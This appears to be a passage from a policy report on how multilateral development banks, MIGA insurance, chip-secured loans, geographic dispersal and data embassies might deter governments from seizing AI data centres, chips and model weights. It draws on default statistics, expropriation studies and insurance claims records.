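Multilateral lenders record a default, which they call non-accrual, when a payment is several months overdue. Humphrey and colleagues collected the figures that three banks published in 2024 for their loans to governments and compared them with rating agencies' figures for other lenders.

| | World Bank (main lending arm) | Asian Development Bank | Inter-American Development Bank | Other lenders to governments |
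|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults recorded | 27 | 10 | 8 | – |
| Average default rate per year | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Average loss after a default | 9.6% | 3.8% | 2.0% | 47–52% |

The World Bank's default rate covers 1981 to 2023 because the bank had no defaults before 1981. The 2.6% figure covers 1975 to 2024 and is for governments rated about B, roughly the average for these banks' borrowers. Outside international debt-relief programmes, borrowers eventually repaid the three banks in full, and the banks' losses come from not charging interest on overdue interest.

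A comparison like this could mislead if multilateral banks lent to more reliable governments than private lenders did. To address this, the consultancy Risk Control used only years in which the same government owed money to both. With data from 1991 to 2020, it found that governments were about 3.5 times less likely to default on the multilateral banks, and that these banks' total losses were 14 times lower.

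Risk Control's *Quantifying Preferred Creditor Treatment by Rating Grade* (2024), which covers four multilateral banks from 1988 to 2022, finds that the effect is largest for the weakest borrowers. For governments rated B or CCC, it estimates that the status cuts the capital a bank needs to hold against a loan to about a tenth. Standard & Poor's and Fitch were then allowing for a cut only to about half. *Multilateral Development Bank Ratings and Preferred Creditor Status* (Perraudin, Powell and Yang, 2016) had already argued that Standard & Poor's gave the status too little weight, and the agency gave it more in 2025. Multilateral banks gain from high estimates of the effect, since better ratings let them lend more, but the difference in default rates is too large to dismiss for that reason.

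*The impact of the preferred creditor status of multilateral development banks* (Sidibe and Paget-Blanc, 2025) reaches the same conclusion using data on government defaults between 1992 and 2022 and a panel of 20 multilateral and 20 commercial banks. It finds fewer defaults and bad loans at the multilateral banks and attributes the difference directly to preferred-creditor status. Commercial banks lend mostly to companies and households, so the comparison of bad loans probably can't support so strong a claim, and Risk Control's matched samples are better evidence.

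More than 40 countries have fallen into arrears with at least one of the four banks in Risk Control's data, though only eight did so in the last ten years. They include Iraq, Syria, Liberia, Somalia, Sudan, Venezuela and several successor states of Yugoslavia. Belarus fell into arrears in 2022, after the World Bank had stopped its programmes there following the invasion of Ukraine. Afghanistan, which had first fallen into arrears in 1993, did so again in 2022, after the Asian Development Bank had suspended its aid when the Taliban took power. Governments at war or under sanctions could expect no new loans, and the model predicts that governments in that position will stop repaying. Venezuela, which had taken Crystallex's mining contract in 2011, defaulted on its loans from the Inter-American Development Bank in 2018. The threat to withhold loans is weakest against governments that have already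 lost access to them, and these include some of the governments most inclined to seize assets.

### Afreximbank's failed claim

The African Export-Import Bank, or Afreximbank, lends to African governments and companies, mainly for trade. Its 1993 founding agreement exempts its assets from restrictions and moratoria in its member states. The bank interprets this as requiring members to exclude its loans from any debt restructuring, and its governors endorsed that view in July 2025. No court has tested this interpretation. The major multilateral banks have similar clauses but do not claim that these give them preferred status.

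Ghana and Zambia, both members of Afreximbank, treated its loans as ordinary debt when they restructured. Ghana stopped paying the bank for two years, and Zambia included about $45 million it owed the bank in its restructuring, according to Afronomicslaw's *Preferred in Principle, Penalised in Practice* (2025). Officials in both countries were reluctant at first, but the Paris Club and other large creditors would not agree to a deal that exempted Afreximbank. Zambia's finance minister said including the bank's loans "was the decision of the creditors – all of them".

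The creditors objected that Afreximbank is partly a business. African states and the African Development Bank control about 65% of its shares. Other investors, some of them private, own the rest, and the bank's dividends rose from $28 million in 2015 to $300 million in 2024. IMF staff had proposed in 2022 that a preferred lender should have only governments as shareholders, a nearly global membership and a record of being exempted from earlier restructurings, but the IMF's directors preferred to judge each case separately. Guzman and colleagues point out that a regional bank without recognised preferred status pays more to borrow, so it has to charge more for its loans, and those higher rates then count against its claim to the status.

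On 25 December 2025, Ghana's finance minister announced a settlement over Afreximbank's $750 million loan (Modern Ghana, *Ghana resolves $750million Afreximbank debt dispute*). The IMF considered the deal comparable to the relief other creditors had given. In January 2026, Fitch cut the bank's credit rating to BB+, which is below investment grade, and called the deal evidence that the bank "did not benefit from its preferred creditor status" (Emejo, 2026, *Fitch Downgrades Afreximbank to ‘BB+’/Stable Amid Concerns Over Ghana’s Debt, Withdraws Ratings*). Afreximbank rejected the downgrade (News Ghana, *Fitch Cites Ghana Debt Deal in Afreximbank Downgrade to Junk Status*).

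The bank kept its access to finance. In March 2026 it borrowed $2 billion from 31 lenders in what it called its largest syndicated loan ever, according to allAfrica's *Un crédit syndiqué de 2 milliards USD, signe de confiance des investisseurs*. The Trade and Development Bank, a similar lender in eastern and southern Africa, responded to the same pressure by removing its dividend-earning shareholders.

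Ghana had joined Afreximbank by treaty, but it needed the IMF and its official creditors more than Afreximbank. A new bank for AI infrastructure would be in a similar position if it had few loans to offer and private shareholders who expected dividends. But it would have an advantage over Afreximbank if it asked only for immunity from seizure. Ghana's other creditors wanted Afreximbank to take a loss because any relief it gave reduced the relief they had to give, and they would have no such reason to want Ghana to seize a data centre.

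### The case for ending the practice

Some economists would make every multilateral bank share the losses. In *On the Preferred Creditor Status of Multilateral Development Banks*, Amegashie (2023) identifies two justifications for the status, which are that the banks lend cheaply and that they lend to countries in distress when others will not. He quantifies the second benefit, then discards the status and outlines a restructuring process that includes the banks. Diwan, Harnoys-Vannier and Kessler make a similar proposal and quantify the first benefit. Presumably a bank that had lent cheaply through a crisis would take a smaller loss than a bondholder, but it would no longer be fully exempt.

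This has the advantage of rewarding lenders for what they do. In the G20's debt talks, China pressed for multilateral banks to join restructurings, and some African governments supported it. The banks and many Western governments replied that losses would raise the banks' borrowing costs, and that the extra interest passed on to poor countries would outweigh the debt relief. A 2023 compromise kept the banks exempt as long as they provide more cheap finance and grants to countries in restructuring than they take out.

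Ending the exemption would matter less for deterring seizure than for debt relief. A government that fears losing access to cheap loans would still fear it if the bank had taken a 10% loss on its last loan. The deterrent would weaken only if such losses made the bank's loans more expensive or harder to get.

### Loans to private companies

Preferred-creditor status applies fully only to loans that a government has taken or guaranteed. Most AI data centres belong to private companies, and if a company can't repay its loan, the order in which the government repays its own creditors makes no difference. For loans to private companies, the status mainly covers access to foreign currency.

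Suppose a data centre company earns local currency and owes foreign lenders $50 million a year. The country runs short of dollars and the central bank forbids companies to buy them, so the company can't pay even though it is profitable. Governments usually exempt repayments to multilateral lenders from such a ban. Risk Control describes this as preferred-creditor status "to a limited degree". Cordella and Powell write that the IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, does not generally claim the status, yet the IFC advertises it to other lenders. They probably use the term differently, with Cordella and Powell meaning priority among a government's debts and the IFC mainly meaning access to currency.

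Private lenders can share this protection by joining an IFC loan. The IFC signs a single agreement for the whole loan, keeps part of it (the A loan) and sells shares in the rest (the B loan) to banks and investment funds, under a structure it created in 1959. According to IFC's *B Loan*, these lenders get the same preferential status as the IFC has on its own loans. The IFC remains the lender of record, so the borrower legally owes it the whole sum. A host government that blocks repayments to the private lenders therefore also blocks repayments to the IFC.

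If the IFC lent $1 billion to a data centre company and sold $800 million of the loan to banks from several countries, those banks would be protected against a currency ban and would benefit from the IFC's legal immunities. They would still share the project's ordinary business risks, according to an IFC brochure (2022). They would also lose money if the host seized the chips, because the company could no longer earn revenue. The IFC's immunity would not protect the chips, which belong to the borrower. After a seizure, the private lenders' main benefit would be that the host was in dispute with the World Bank Group as well as with them.

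Sharing the protection too widely may weaken it. Humphrey and colleagues describe this worry for loans to governments, where multilateral banks have begun to pass some of the risk to private insurers. A government that thinks it is repaying anonymous investors may feel less need to repay them first, and other creditors may refuse to exempt a loan that benefits private investors. The deals so far have been small. Two by the Inter-American Development Bank, for example, each covered $300 million of loans, and bank staff doubted that they could expand such deals much. A single frontier data centre can cost tens of billions of dollars, so a multilateral bank that financed several this way would be sharing its status on an untried scale.

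### Turning compensation into protected debt

Preferred status could be more useful for making a government pay compensation than for protecting the data centre. The World Bank had guaranteed some of Argentina's and Ghana's bonds before the two governments defaulted, in 2001 and 2022 respectively. It paid the bondholders the guaranteed amount, and the payment automatically became a loan to the government. As Humphrey and colleagues point out, this turned a private claim that the government could restructure into a multilateral claim that it would be expected to repay in full.

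A guarantee could do the same for an owner whose data centre the host takes. The host would agree beforehand that if it seized the data centre and failed to pay an arbitration award, a multilateral bank would pay the owner and the host would owe the bank. For the borrowing host in the earlier example, an award of $250 million had a deterrent value of only about $60 million, because the government expected to pay late or never. If it instead had to repay the bank in equal instalments over ten years, with 4% interest, and its own borrowing costs were 12%, this would be equivalent to paying about $178 million today. The host stops gaining from seizure once the expected compensation exceeds $130 million, so the guarantee would deter it.

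The host's other creditors might object, because the guarantee would put a private company's claim ahead of theirs. World Bank staff told Humphrey and colleagues that, after Argentina and Ghana, they would be cautious with such guarantees and use them for bank loans rather than bonds. Scale is also a problem, because in June 2025 the World Bank's main lending arm had only $3.8 billion of guarantees outstanding in total. That would cover many ordinary data centres in developing countries but is less than the cost of one frontier data centre.

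### Loans secured on chips

A lender could also take security over the chips, which gives it the right to seize and sell them if the borrower doesn't pay. Commercial lenders already do this. In 2023 the American cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips. Security would give a multilateral bank a legal claim on the chips themselves, which preferred-creditor status does not.

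Loans are hard to enforce against a host state. If a private borrower stops paying, the lender goes to court and the court's officers hand over the chips. But if the host state has taken the chips, those officers work for the government that the lender is trying to enforce against. An English judge can't send bailiffs into a data centre in another country, even if the loan agreement specifies English law.

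Security over assets outside the host state is easier to enforce. Foreign customers of the data centre could pay into an account in London, and the lender could have the right to take the money in that account after a seizure. If 60% of the revenue came through the account, a government that seized the data centre for its income would lose that 60%. The arrangement would do little to deter a government that wanted the chips for its own models. A lender able to disable the chips from abroad would have more leverage over that government, but the leverage would come from a technical lock and not from the loan.

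Chips also make poor security for a long loan. If they lose a third of their value each year, $1 billion of chips is worth about $300 million after three years, while development banks often lend for 15 years or more. Pledging government-owned chips to a new lender is also complicated, because the World Bank's standard loan terms entitle it to an equal share in any security over public assets that a government gives another foreign lender.

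### What the logic needs from each host

The reason a government keeps repaying multilateral banks will also stop it from seizing AI assets only if it meets several conditions. The three example hosts differ in how many they meet.

| Condition | Borrowing host | Rich importing host | Developer's home state |
|---|---|---|---|
| It expects to need multilateral loans again | Yes | Only in a severe crisis | No |
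| It cannot borrow on similar terms elsewhere | Usually | It can | It can |
| The banks would stop lending after a seizure | Only if they adopt such a rule | They have little to withhold | They have nothing to withhold |
| The lost loans are worth more than the gain from seizing | For a modest data centre | No | No |
| Outsiders can see the seizure | Yes for chips and buildings, doubtful for weights | The same | The same |

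The third condition is not yet met anywhere. The banks stop lending when a government misses payments, which is easy to establish because the loan contract sets the amount and the date. Seizure has no such clear definition, and it is especially hard to define when a government does it through special taxes and withheld licences. The World Bank has a policy that lets it withhold new loans during a dispute over expropriation, but it decides case by case, and its board includes governments that want good relations with the host. To copy the commitment in Cordella and Powell's model, the banks would have to agree in advance which acts count as seizure and suspend lending automatically when one occurs.

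The threat of suspending loans would also be modest in money terms. The borrowing host will refrain from seizing the data centre only if it stands to lose more than $50 million of finance and investment. If a suspension made it borrow $500 million elsewhere for three years, at an interest rate four points higher, it would pay an extra $60 million, which is just enough to deter it. If the data centre were worth $1 billion to the host instead of $500 million, and nothing else changed, the loss would have to exceed $300 million, five times what the suspension would cost it. Cordella and Powell's lender deals with this problem by keeping its loans small. The equivalent for AI is to keep the data centre small relative to the country's borrowing, which rules out most frontier sites.

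A borrowing host may also find another lender. A great power that wanted access to the seized chips could offer to replace the suspended loans, and might consider that a low price to pay. In Cordella and Powell's model, a country that can borrow on equal terms elsewhere has little to lose by falling out with a multilateral bank.

Multilateral lenders have leverage over a rich country only while it needs rescuing. Greece missed a payment to the IMF on 30 June 2015 and cleared its arrears three weeks later, with the help of a bridging loan from the EU. Though wealthy by world standards, it needed the next loan as badly as any poor country. A rich importing host with sound finances doesn't need such loans, and may well be lending money to the World Bank.

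Multilateral banks have less leverage over the developer's home state than that state has over them. The United States doesn't borrow from the World Bank and is its largest shareholder, with about 16% of the votes, enough to block any change to the bank's articles. The IFC lends only in developing countries, so it could not protect an American data centre by lending to it. If the bank criticised an American seizure, Washington could withhold its share of the next capital increase. China, the other main home of AI developers, does have World Bank loans, but they amount to roughly a thousandth of its annual output. China is also the largest shareholder of another multilateral bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.

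## Using multilateral lenders and insurers to protect private investments

A multilateral lender or insurer can protect a data centre it doesn't own if the host government fears losing its next loans for roads, schools or its own budget after a seizure. In the seizure test, that fear raises F, the lost finance. An insurer that pays the owner and then reclaims the money from the government also raises E, the expected compensation.

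### How a dispute becomes a debt

Suppose an American cloud company spends $300 million on a data centre in a country that borrows from the World Bank. The company insures the investment against expropriation with the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), the World Bank Group's political risk insurer. Under its founding treaty, MIGA cannot issue a guarantee until the host government approves it, so the government knows from the start that a seizure would involve the World Bank Group.

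A year later, a minister demands control of the site. The company must report the problem to MIGA as early as possible, and MIGA tries to mediate. If mediation fails and MIGA accepts the company's claim, it pays the company and may seek reimbursement from the government, according to MIGA's *Dispute Resolution*. The government then owes the World Bank Group, as it would under the bank guarantees discussed earlier.

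Mediation can bring in officials who would have to deal with the consequences of acting against an investor. In 1998, Guatemala's energy minister wanted to change a power company's contract. MIGA told the finance ministry about the likely financial damage, and the ministry eventually prevailed, as Jensen and colleagues describe. In China, MIGA asked the central government to restrain local officials. Mediation partly solves the problem that the people who decide on a seizure often don't bear the consequences, but it can't help if the president and the finance minister both want the asset.

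The political economist Theodore Moran has called MIGA cover a "tripwire", because even a small guarantee can lead other lenders to make their loans conditional on the government honouring it. On this view, a $50 million guarantee could protect a $5 billion site, but the loans the government would risk losing don't grow with the site's value.

### MIGA's cover and its claims record

The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA) insures cross-border investments in developing member countries. Its expropriation cover pays for losses when a government deprives the investor of ownership or control of all or a substantial part of the investment, according to MIGA's *Management's Discussion & Analysis and Financial Statements* (2024). MIGA sells separate cover for currency restrictions, for war and civil disturbance, and for cases where a government ignores a court or arbitration ruling on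 a broken contract.

Contracts usually last up to 15 years, sometimes 20, and typically cover up to 90% of an equity investment. MIGA earned $272 million in premiums in the year to June 2024, on guarantees that averaged about $30 billion. This works out to an average price of about 0.9% of the insured amount per year, though the figure includes products other than expropriation cover. Prices also vary by project and country.

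Three features of the cover limit its use for AI:

- MIGA's founding treaty excludes non-discriminatory measures that governments normally take to regulate their economies. A law that made every data centre reserve capacity for the state might fall under this exclusion.
- After a total expropriation, MIGA pays the net book value of an equity investment, which is its cost less depreciation. Companies write off AI chips within a few years, so the cover shrinks quickly unless the owner insures new chips as they arrive.
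- An official who copies model weights takes neither ownership nor control from the developer, so the developer would probably have no claim.

MIGA has paid very few expropriation claims since it was founded in 1988. Moustafa (2011), in *MIGA's Claims Experience & Processes*, lists two. MIGA paid $15 million over an Indonesian case in 1999 and later recovered the full amount. Reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) bore $10.5 million of that payment. MIGA also paid $558,000 over an Argentine case in 2004 and was still trying to recover it in 2011. MIGA's undated account of its dispute work also lists two disputes it failed to resolve and eight claims for war and civil disturbance. By June 2024, the total claims MIGA had paid since its founding came to 0.8% of the total premiums it had collected.

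The number of paid claims understates how often governments put pressure on insured investors. By Moustafa's figures, MIGA handled between nine and 14 possible claims in each financial year from 2005 to 2009, and resolved only 15 in that time. MIGA may also soon pay out more in claims. Its reserve for claims, before reinsurance, rose from $635 million in June 2025 to $1.05 billion in September 2026, according to the World Bank's *Financial Results*, but the accounts don't separate expropriation from war damage and other losses.

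### Expropriations from 1971 to 2006

Jensen, Johnston and colleagues ran the main statistical test of whether multilateral lending deters expropriation. They counted 439 expropriations in 80 developing countries between 1971 and 2006 and compared each country with itself at other times. They controlled for income, growth, trade, foreign investment, natural resources, democracy, oil prices, the previous year's expropriations and a steady trend over time.

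In a year when a country had an IMF programme for at least five months, it expropriated 39% less than the model otherwise predicted. Multiplying a country's debt to the World Bank by about 2.7 (one unit on the model's logarithmic scale) went with 20% fewer expropriations, so doubling the debt would go with about 14% fewer. A financial crisis in the previous year went with a larger fall, of 54%.

The results for the IMF and the World Bank are less stable than these figures suggest, as the study's other tests show:

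| Test | IMF programme | World Bank debt, per log unit |
|---|---|---|
| Each tested separately | 39% fewer expropriations | 20% fewer |
| Both in one model | 36% fewer, weaker evidence | 18% fewer, weaker evidence |
| Counting only whether a country expropriated at all that year | Similar to the main result | No clear effect |
| Expropriations of US investors, from a US government insurer's data | Fewer | No clear effect |
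| Allowing for global changes from year to year | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Correcting for which countries borrow | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Jensen and colleagues say that the American data give only "partial support" for their claim about multilateral lenders. They suspect that the year-by-year test fails because expropriation and borrowing both follow patterns over time. Those patterns are a serious problem for the main result too. Governments carried out 375 of the 439 expropriations before 1980 and only 64 in the next 27 years. A steady trend can't capture such a sudden fall, so anything that was higher after 1980, including debt to the World Bank, may appear to deter expropriation.

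The last test in the table uses changes in how much cash the IMF and the World Bank had available to lend to try to isolate changes in borrowing that have nothing to do with a country's own conduct. Jensen and colleagues found no sign that the choice of borrowers had distorted their main results, so they prefer those results. But the test could hardly have detected a distortion, because its estimates were so imprecise that they are compatible with IMF programmes either preventing nearly all expropriations or greatly increasing them.

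Timing is another difficulty. The study measures World Bank debt a year before the expropriations but IMF programmes in the same year. If the IMF refuses a programme to a government that has just seized a mine, expropriations will appear less common under IMF programmes even if the programmes deterred no government.

If the 39% effect is real, it is useful but modest. Between 1980 and 2006, the average country in the data expropriated at a rate of about once every 34 years. A 39% cut would lengthen that to about once every 55 years, which still leaves a risk of roughly one in four over the 15 years of a typical guarantee.

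### Thirty-four insured disputes

The study also follows 34 disputes from 1998 to 2010 that could have led to a claim for expropriation or breach of contract but did not. It draws on MIGA's documents and telephone interviews with MIGA staff. Ten of the disputes involved power companies and four involved telecoms. Only seven arose from an economic crisis. Most were about prices, fees, licences or contracts signed by an earlier government.

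The clearest threat against a government came in Moldova in 2003. MIGA staff said the government was harassing a Spanish power company to make it sell to a Russian one. The president of the World Bank and the Spanish prime minister sent letters threatening to cut off support from the World Bank, the IFC and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. In Benin, the government demanded a large advance payment from a foreign mobile phone company but not from its local competitors. The pressure subsided after the World Bank threatened to withhold future grants.

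The same threat was less credible in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which was reviewing its mining contracts in 2008. The World Bank was running important programmes there after the civil war and was reluctant to end them. A development bank may find it hardest to punish the countries that depend on it most, because ending its programmes would hurt ordinary people.

Lenders sometimes paid for a settlement instead. In Nicaragua and Guatemala, the Inter-American Development Bank helped fund power contracts that were using up the governments' foreign currency. In Uganda, the World Bank agreed with the government that the American company AES's contract to generate electricity was too favourable to the company, and AES accepted more of the risk. MIGA avoided a claim in these cases, but AES gave up part of what it had been promised. A government that wanted better terms could conclude that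 starting a dispute would help it get them.

The 34 cases can't show how often insurance works, because the researchers chose disputes that had not led to a claim, and a few were still under negotiation. Over the same period MIGA paid two claims arising from economic crises, in Indonesia and Argentina, but adding these would still leave no similar uninsured companies for comparison. Comparing insured and uninsured projects could also be biased in either direction, because investors have more reason to buy cover where they expect trouble, while MIGA screens out projects that look unsound.

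The study's best comparison comes from Luis Dodero, who was general counsel of Spain's state export insurer before he took the same job at MIGA. He said that at the Spanish insurer, many potential claims became actual ones and ministers often refused to see him, whereas ministers usually met him the next day when he came for MIGA. He had an interest in praising MIGA, but since both institutions sold insurance, his account fits the idea that access to World Bank money explains the difference.

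### Power and water contracts that failed

Deterrence also failed in infrastructure disputes. *Making Foreign Investment Safe* (Wells and Ahmed, 2007) studies foreign investors in Indonesia, where the state electricity company had signed many contracts to buy electricity at prices fixed in dollars. When the currency collapsed and demand fell in the financial crisis of 1997–98, the company owed far more than its customers could pay. Indonesia suspended several projects, including an Enron plant that was the subject of MIGA's $15 million claim. Indonesia had approved the insurance and badly needed the IMF and the World Bank at the time, but it still broke the contract. MIGA got its money back, but Enron never built the plant.

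The Hub power plant in Pakistan had the World Bank's first guarantee for a private infrastructure project. In 1998 a new government accused the company of corruption, and the state utility stopped paying the full price for its electricity. The dispute ended in 2000 with a lower price. The owners kept the plant, so the case counts as a success at preventing seizure, but much less of one at protecting the value of the investment.

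Erik Woodhouse of Stanford University reached a similar conclusion in 2006 from a study of private power projects in 13 developing countries. Guarantees, arbitration clauses and similar devices often failed when a contract became too expensive for the host country, and investors who kept their prices close to those of other power plants did better. Both studies cover breach of contract more than outright seizure, so they offer little evidence of how a government would treat a data centre it wanted for military reasons.

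A ten-year contract to sell AI computing power to a government would have the same weakness, because the price of computing falls fast. A government that agreed in 2026 to pay a fixed price until 2036 would soon be paying several times the market rate. A price that follows the market would remove that reason to break the contract and probably protect the owner better than a larger insurance policy.

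Argentina shows how this leverage can run out. The IFC had lent to and owned shares in Aguas Argentinas, a French-led company that supplied water to Buenos Aires. Argentina froze the company's prices during its 2002 crisis. France's economy minister reminded the government that it needed French support at the IMF, according to an account that Jensen and colleagues cite. In January 2006 Argentina repaid all its IMF debt early, and in March it cancelled the water contract. The timing suggests that the repayment made Argentina more willing to cancel, but doesn't prove it, because the government also had complaints about the quality of the water.

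### The World Bank's rule on open disputes

Under Operational Policy 7.40, the World Bank considers whether to continue new lending to a country in an expropriation dispute if it believes both that the country is not making reasonable efforts to settle and that the dispute is substantially harming the country's international credit standing. The bank tries to encourage a settlement but avoids judging who is right.

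This leaves a government considerable room to seize assets and keep borrowing. It can open negotiations and prolong them, which may count as a reasonable effort. The seizure of a single data centre might also do little harm to the credit of a country that was paying its bondholders on time, in which case the second condition would not be met and the bank could go on lending.

The World Bank has stopped lending to governments that expropriated property, but it is hard to tell how much the expropriations influenced its decisions. It made no new loans to Chile under President Salvador Allende, whose government took over the large American copper mines in 1971. The bank said that Chile was not creditworthy, while Chile blamed American pressure. The loss of new loans did not persuade Allende to return the mines. Member governments can also try to block loans by voting against them on the bank's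 board, and American law requires the US government to do so in some expropriation disputes.

The bank could instead suspend new lending automatically when the host took over an insured data centre, and resume it when the host had repaid the insurer or returned the site. But borrowing countries have votes on the board too, and many would oppose a rule that put their health and education loans at risk to protect a foreign technology company. The bank could partly address this objection by exempting grants and emergency aid, but that would weaken the threat.

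### Why private lenders value a multilateral partner

Commercial banks evidently think a loan is safer when a multilateral bank takes part. Gurara, Presbitero and Sarmiento (2018), in *Borrowing costs and the role of multilateral development banks*, studied about 17,000 loans that groups of banks made to companies in 107 developing countries. Loans with a multilateral bank in the group cost 0.96 percentage points more on average and ran 32 months longer, probably because these banks take on riskier projects. But the extra interest that risky borrowers normally pay was 37% lower when a multilateral bank was in the group.

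More private lending also follows when a multilateral bank joins a loan. Broccolini, Lotti and colleagues (2018) found in *Mobilization Effects of Multilateral Development Banks* that companies in the same country and sector, such as infrastructure, received about 2.45 more loans from private banks alone over that year and the next two. The average number of such loans was 0.76 a year. The extra lending was worth 0.16% of the country's GDP. Private lending had not been rising beforehand, which makes it less likely that the multilateral banks had picked sectors that were already growing. The effect was weaker and often not statistically significant in low-income countries, which are among the hosts most dependent on multilateral loans.

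Neither study measures seizures. Private banks may value a multilateral partner because it knows the country, supervises the borrower or has preferred creditor status, even if it does not deter expropriation. Lenders could also misjudge how much protection they get. The extra lending may still help deter seizures indirectly, because a country with more foreign lenders in the same industry has more finance to lose if a seizure scares them away.

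### How much cover a frontier data centre would need

Multilateral institutions finance data centres, but on a small scale. In 2025 the IFC agreed to lend $100 million to Raxio, which builds data centres in several African countries. *Accelerating Artificial Intelligence Investment in Emerging Markets* (Graf, Nedayvoda and Smeets, 2026) mentions data centres among the investments the IFC has appraised. Nobody appears to publish a total for all the multilateral banks, so the best available comparison is with these institutions' total capacity across all industries.

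The IFC committed $71.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, according to Graf and colleagues. MIGA issued a record $9.5 billion of guarantees for 44 projects that year, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2025), or about $216 million per project. The largest recent arrangement mentioned in the World Bank's *Noteworthy in Fiscal 2026* (2026) is a framework for up to $3.5 billion of MIGA guarantees for investments in several countries by companies owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. ICIEC, the Islamic Development Bank's insurance arm, had $7.6 billion of insurance outstanding in 2025.

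In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of an AI data centre at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt of power, including the chips. The table uses the lower figure for a one-gigawatt site.

| Commitment | Amount ($ billion) | Share of one $50 billion data centre |
|---|---|---|
| IFC loan to Raxio | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| Average MIGA guarantee per project, 2025 | 0.22 | 0.4% |
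| MIGA framework for the Saudi fund's companies | 3.5 | 7% |
| All ICIEC insurance outstanding, 2025 | 7.6 | 15% |
| All new MIGA guarantees, 2025 | 9.5 | 19% |
| All MIGA guarantees outstanding, June 2024 | 31.5 | 63% |
| All IFC commitments, 2025 | 71.7 | 143% |

MIGA could not safely insure such a site on its own. Covering 90% of $50 billion would expose it to a loss of $45 billion. It passes almost 70% of its exposure to reinsurers, according to the World Bank's *A Major Guarantee Milestone*, but even with 70% reinsured it would keep $13.5 billion of that exposure. Its equity in March 2026 was $2.2 billion, according to its *Condensed Quarterly Financial Statements* (2026). It would need new capital from its member governments, or a separate fund for AI in which they bore most of any loss. At the average price of 0.9% of the amount insured, the owner would pay about $400 million a year.

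The borrowing host's data centre is small enough for existing cover. Suppose MIGA pays its owner $270 million soon after the site opens, and the government has to repay this in three equal yearly instalments without interest. With borrowing costs of 12%, that is equivalent to paying about $216 million today. The host no longer gains from seizing the data centre if it expects to pay more than $130 million, so the insurance deters it if it thinks the chance of having to repay is above 60%. Indonesia's full repayment suggests that a government that still wants World Bank loans would expect to pay. Owners could raise the chance further by insuring with and borrowing from several institutions that the host needs.

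Rich importing hosts are sometimes eligible for MIGA cover. MIGA's founding treaty classes the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as developing members, although neither needs World Bank loans. In the invented example, E would have to rise from $1 billion to more than $8.5 billion to deter the host. If the host had to repay a $3.5 billion guarantee in full, it would still be $5 billion better off by seizing the assets. MIGA could also refuse to insure the host's own investments abroad, but this would cost the host little. If the Saudi fund's companies had to pay one percentage point more for $3.5 billion of private cover, they would pay an extra $35 million a year.

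Private insurers can cover sites in rich countries, but they have no loans to withhold from a government that seizes one. In 2022 Russia kept several hundred foreign-owned aircraft after sanctions forced the owners to end the leases. Many owners were insured, and in June 2025 a London court ordered insurers to pay the leasing company AerCap and others. The insurance moved the loss to the insurers but did not stop Russia from keeping the planes.

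Multilateral insurance offers almost no protection in a developer's home state. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA) can't insure investments in the United States, because its treaty classes the country as a developed member. It can insure foreign investments in China, but the leading Chinese developers are mostly run from China. MIGA's successes there also relied on the central government overruling local officials. If Beijing decided to take over a developer, MIGA would have no higher authority to appeal to.

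## Placing and locking assets so that a seizure yields little

A government that needs no loans and fears no penalties may still leave a data centre alone if it could make little use of the site afterwards. The seizure test represents this with q, the share of an asset's value that the state can use after a seizure. On the earlier invented figures, the borrowing host that risks losing only the cloud company stops gaining from seizure once q falls to 0.44. The threshold is 0.425 for the rich importing host and 0.55 for the developer's home state. Owners can lower q by keeping part of what the state wants in another country, or by fitting locks that stop the equipment working without permission from abroad.

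### Keeping assets in several countries

Bostrom suggests that an American AI company could place some of its data centres and model weights overseas, so that the US government would know in advance that a seizure would not capture them. A 1946 American plan would have balanced nuclear plants among nations for a similar reason. Forethought's proposal for a joint project would put half of the computing power in the United States and the rest in other founding countries.

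The home state in the invented example starts with q at 0.7, so bringing q down to 0.55 would mean putting a little over a fifth of the usable value out of its reach. Moving half of the chips abroad would be more than enough if value were proportional to the number of chips. It probably isn't, because a defence ministry with one urgent job might get most of what it wants from the first tenth of the chips. Dispersal also does little to protect weights. Every site that runs a model needs a copy of its weights, so a government that seizes one such site gets the whole model.

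Assets abroad are out of reach only if the people who control them can refuse orders from home. In October 1981, when France was about to nationalise the bank Paribas, its chairman let friendly foreign investors gain control of its Swiss and Belgian subsidiaries. When the state took over the bank a few months later, it did not gain control of either subsidiary. If Paribas had still owned them outright, the government could have appointed new directors and directed what the subsidiaries did. Likewise, if an AI company keeps its model weights in a wholly owned Dutch subsidiary, whoever takes over the parent company can order the subsidiary to send them home.

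Dispersal also puts assets within reach of more governments. Bostrom sees some advantage in this, because states that host an American company's data centres could seize them if the US government broke its promises to foreign shareholders. But they could also seize them for other reasons. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host states could gain leverage over American decisions because moving a data centre is so expensive. It also warns that their laws may let them compel companies to disclose data or alter operations.

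Other countries can attack the sites too. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East, and the fire-suppression systems caused water damage as well. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain facility because it supported American military operations. Brookings points out that no agreement with a host state can guarantee a site's physical safety.

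An easier option for a developer operating in a foreign country is to keep its best weights out of that country. Brookings explains that companies like to answer users' requests from nearby data centres because responses are faster, but they can train models almost anywhere. A developer could therefore run last year's model in the host country and serve its newest one from elsewhere. Users of the newest model would wait slightly longer for each answer, and a host that seized the site would get chips and an outdated model.

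### Data embassies

A data embassy is all or part of a data centre that a host state gives special legal status, so that another country's law applies to what is inside. Under a treaty signed in 2017, Estonia keeps copies of important government records in a data embassy in Luxembourg so that its administration could continue after an invasion or cyberattack. The protection resembles an ordinary embassy's. Under the Vienna Convention of 1961, the host's officials may not enter an embassy without permission, and its property is immune from search and requisition.

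The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) sets out a voluntary framework for extending data embassies to AI computing. The two countries would settle political commitment, the legal basis, data handling, technical safeguards and rules for daily operation. The framework deals with host interference mainly through immunities, limits on access and plans for leaving. For example, it recommends logging every host request for data access and allowing encryption whose keys no intermediary holds. It also suggests time-limited protections so that a surge in the host's demand does not crowd out the guest. These would help against a mild form of creeping expropriation.

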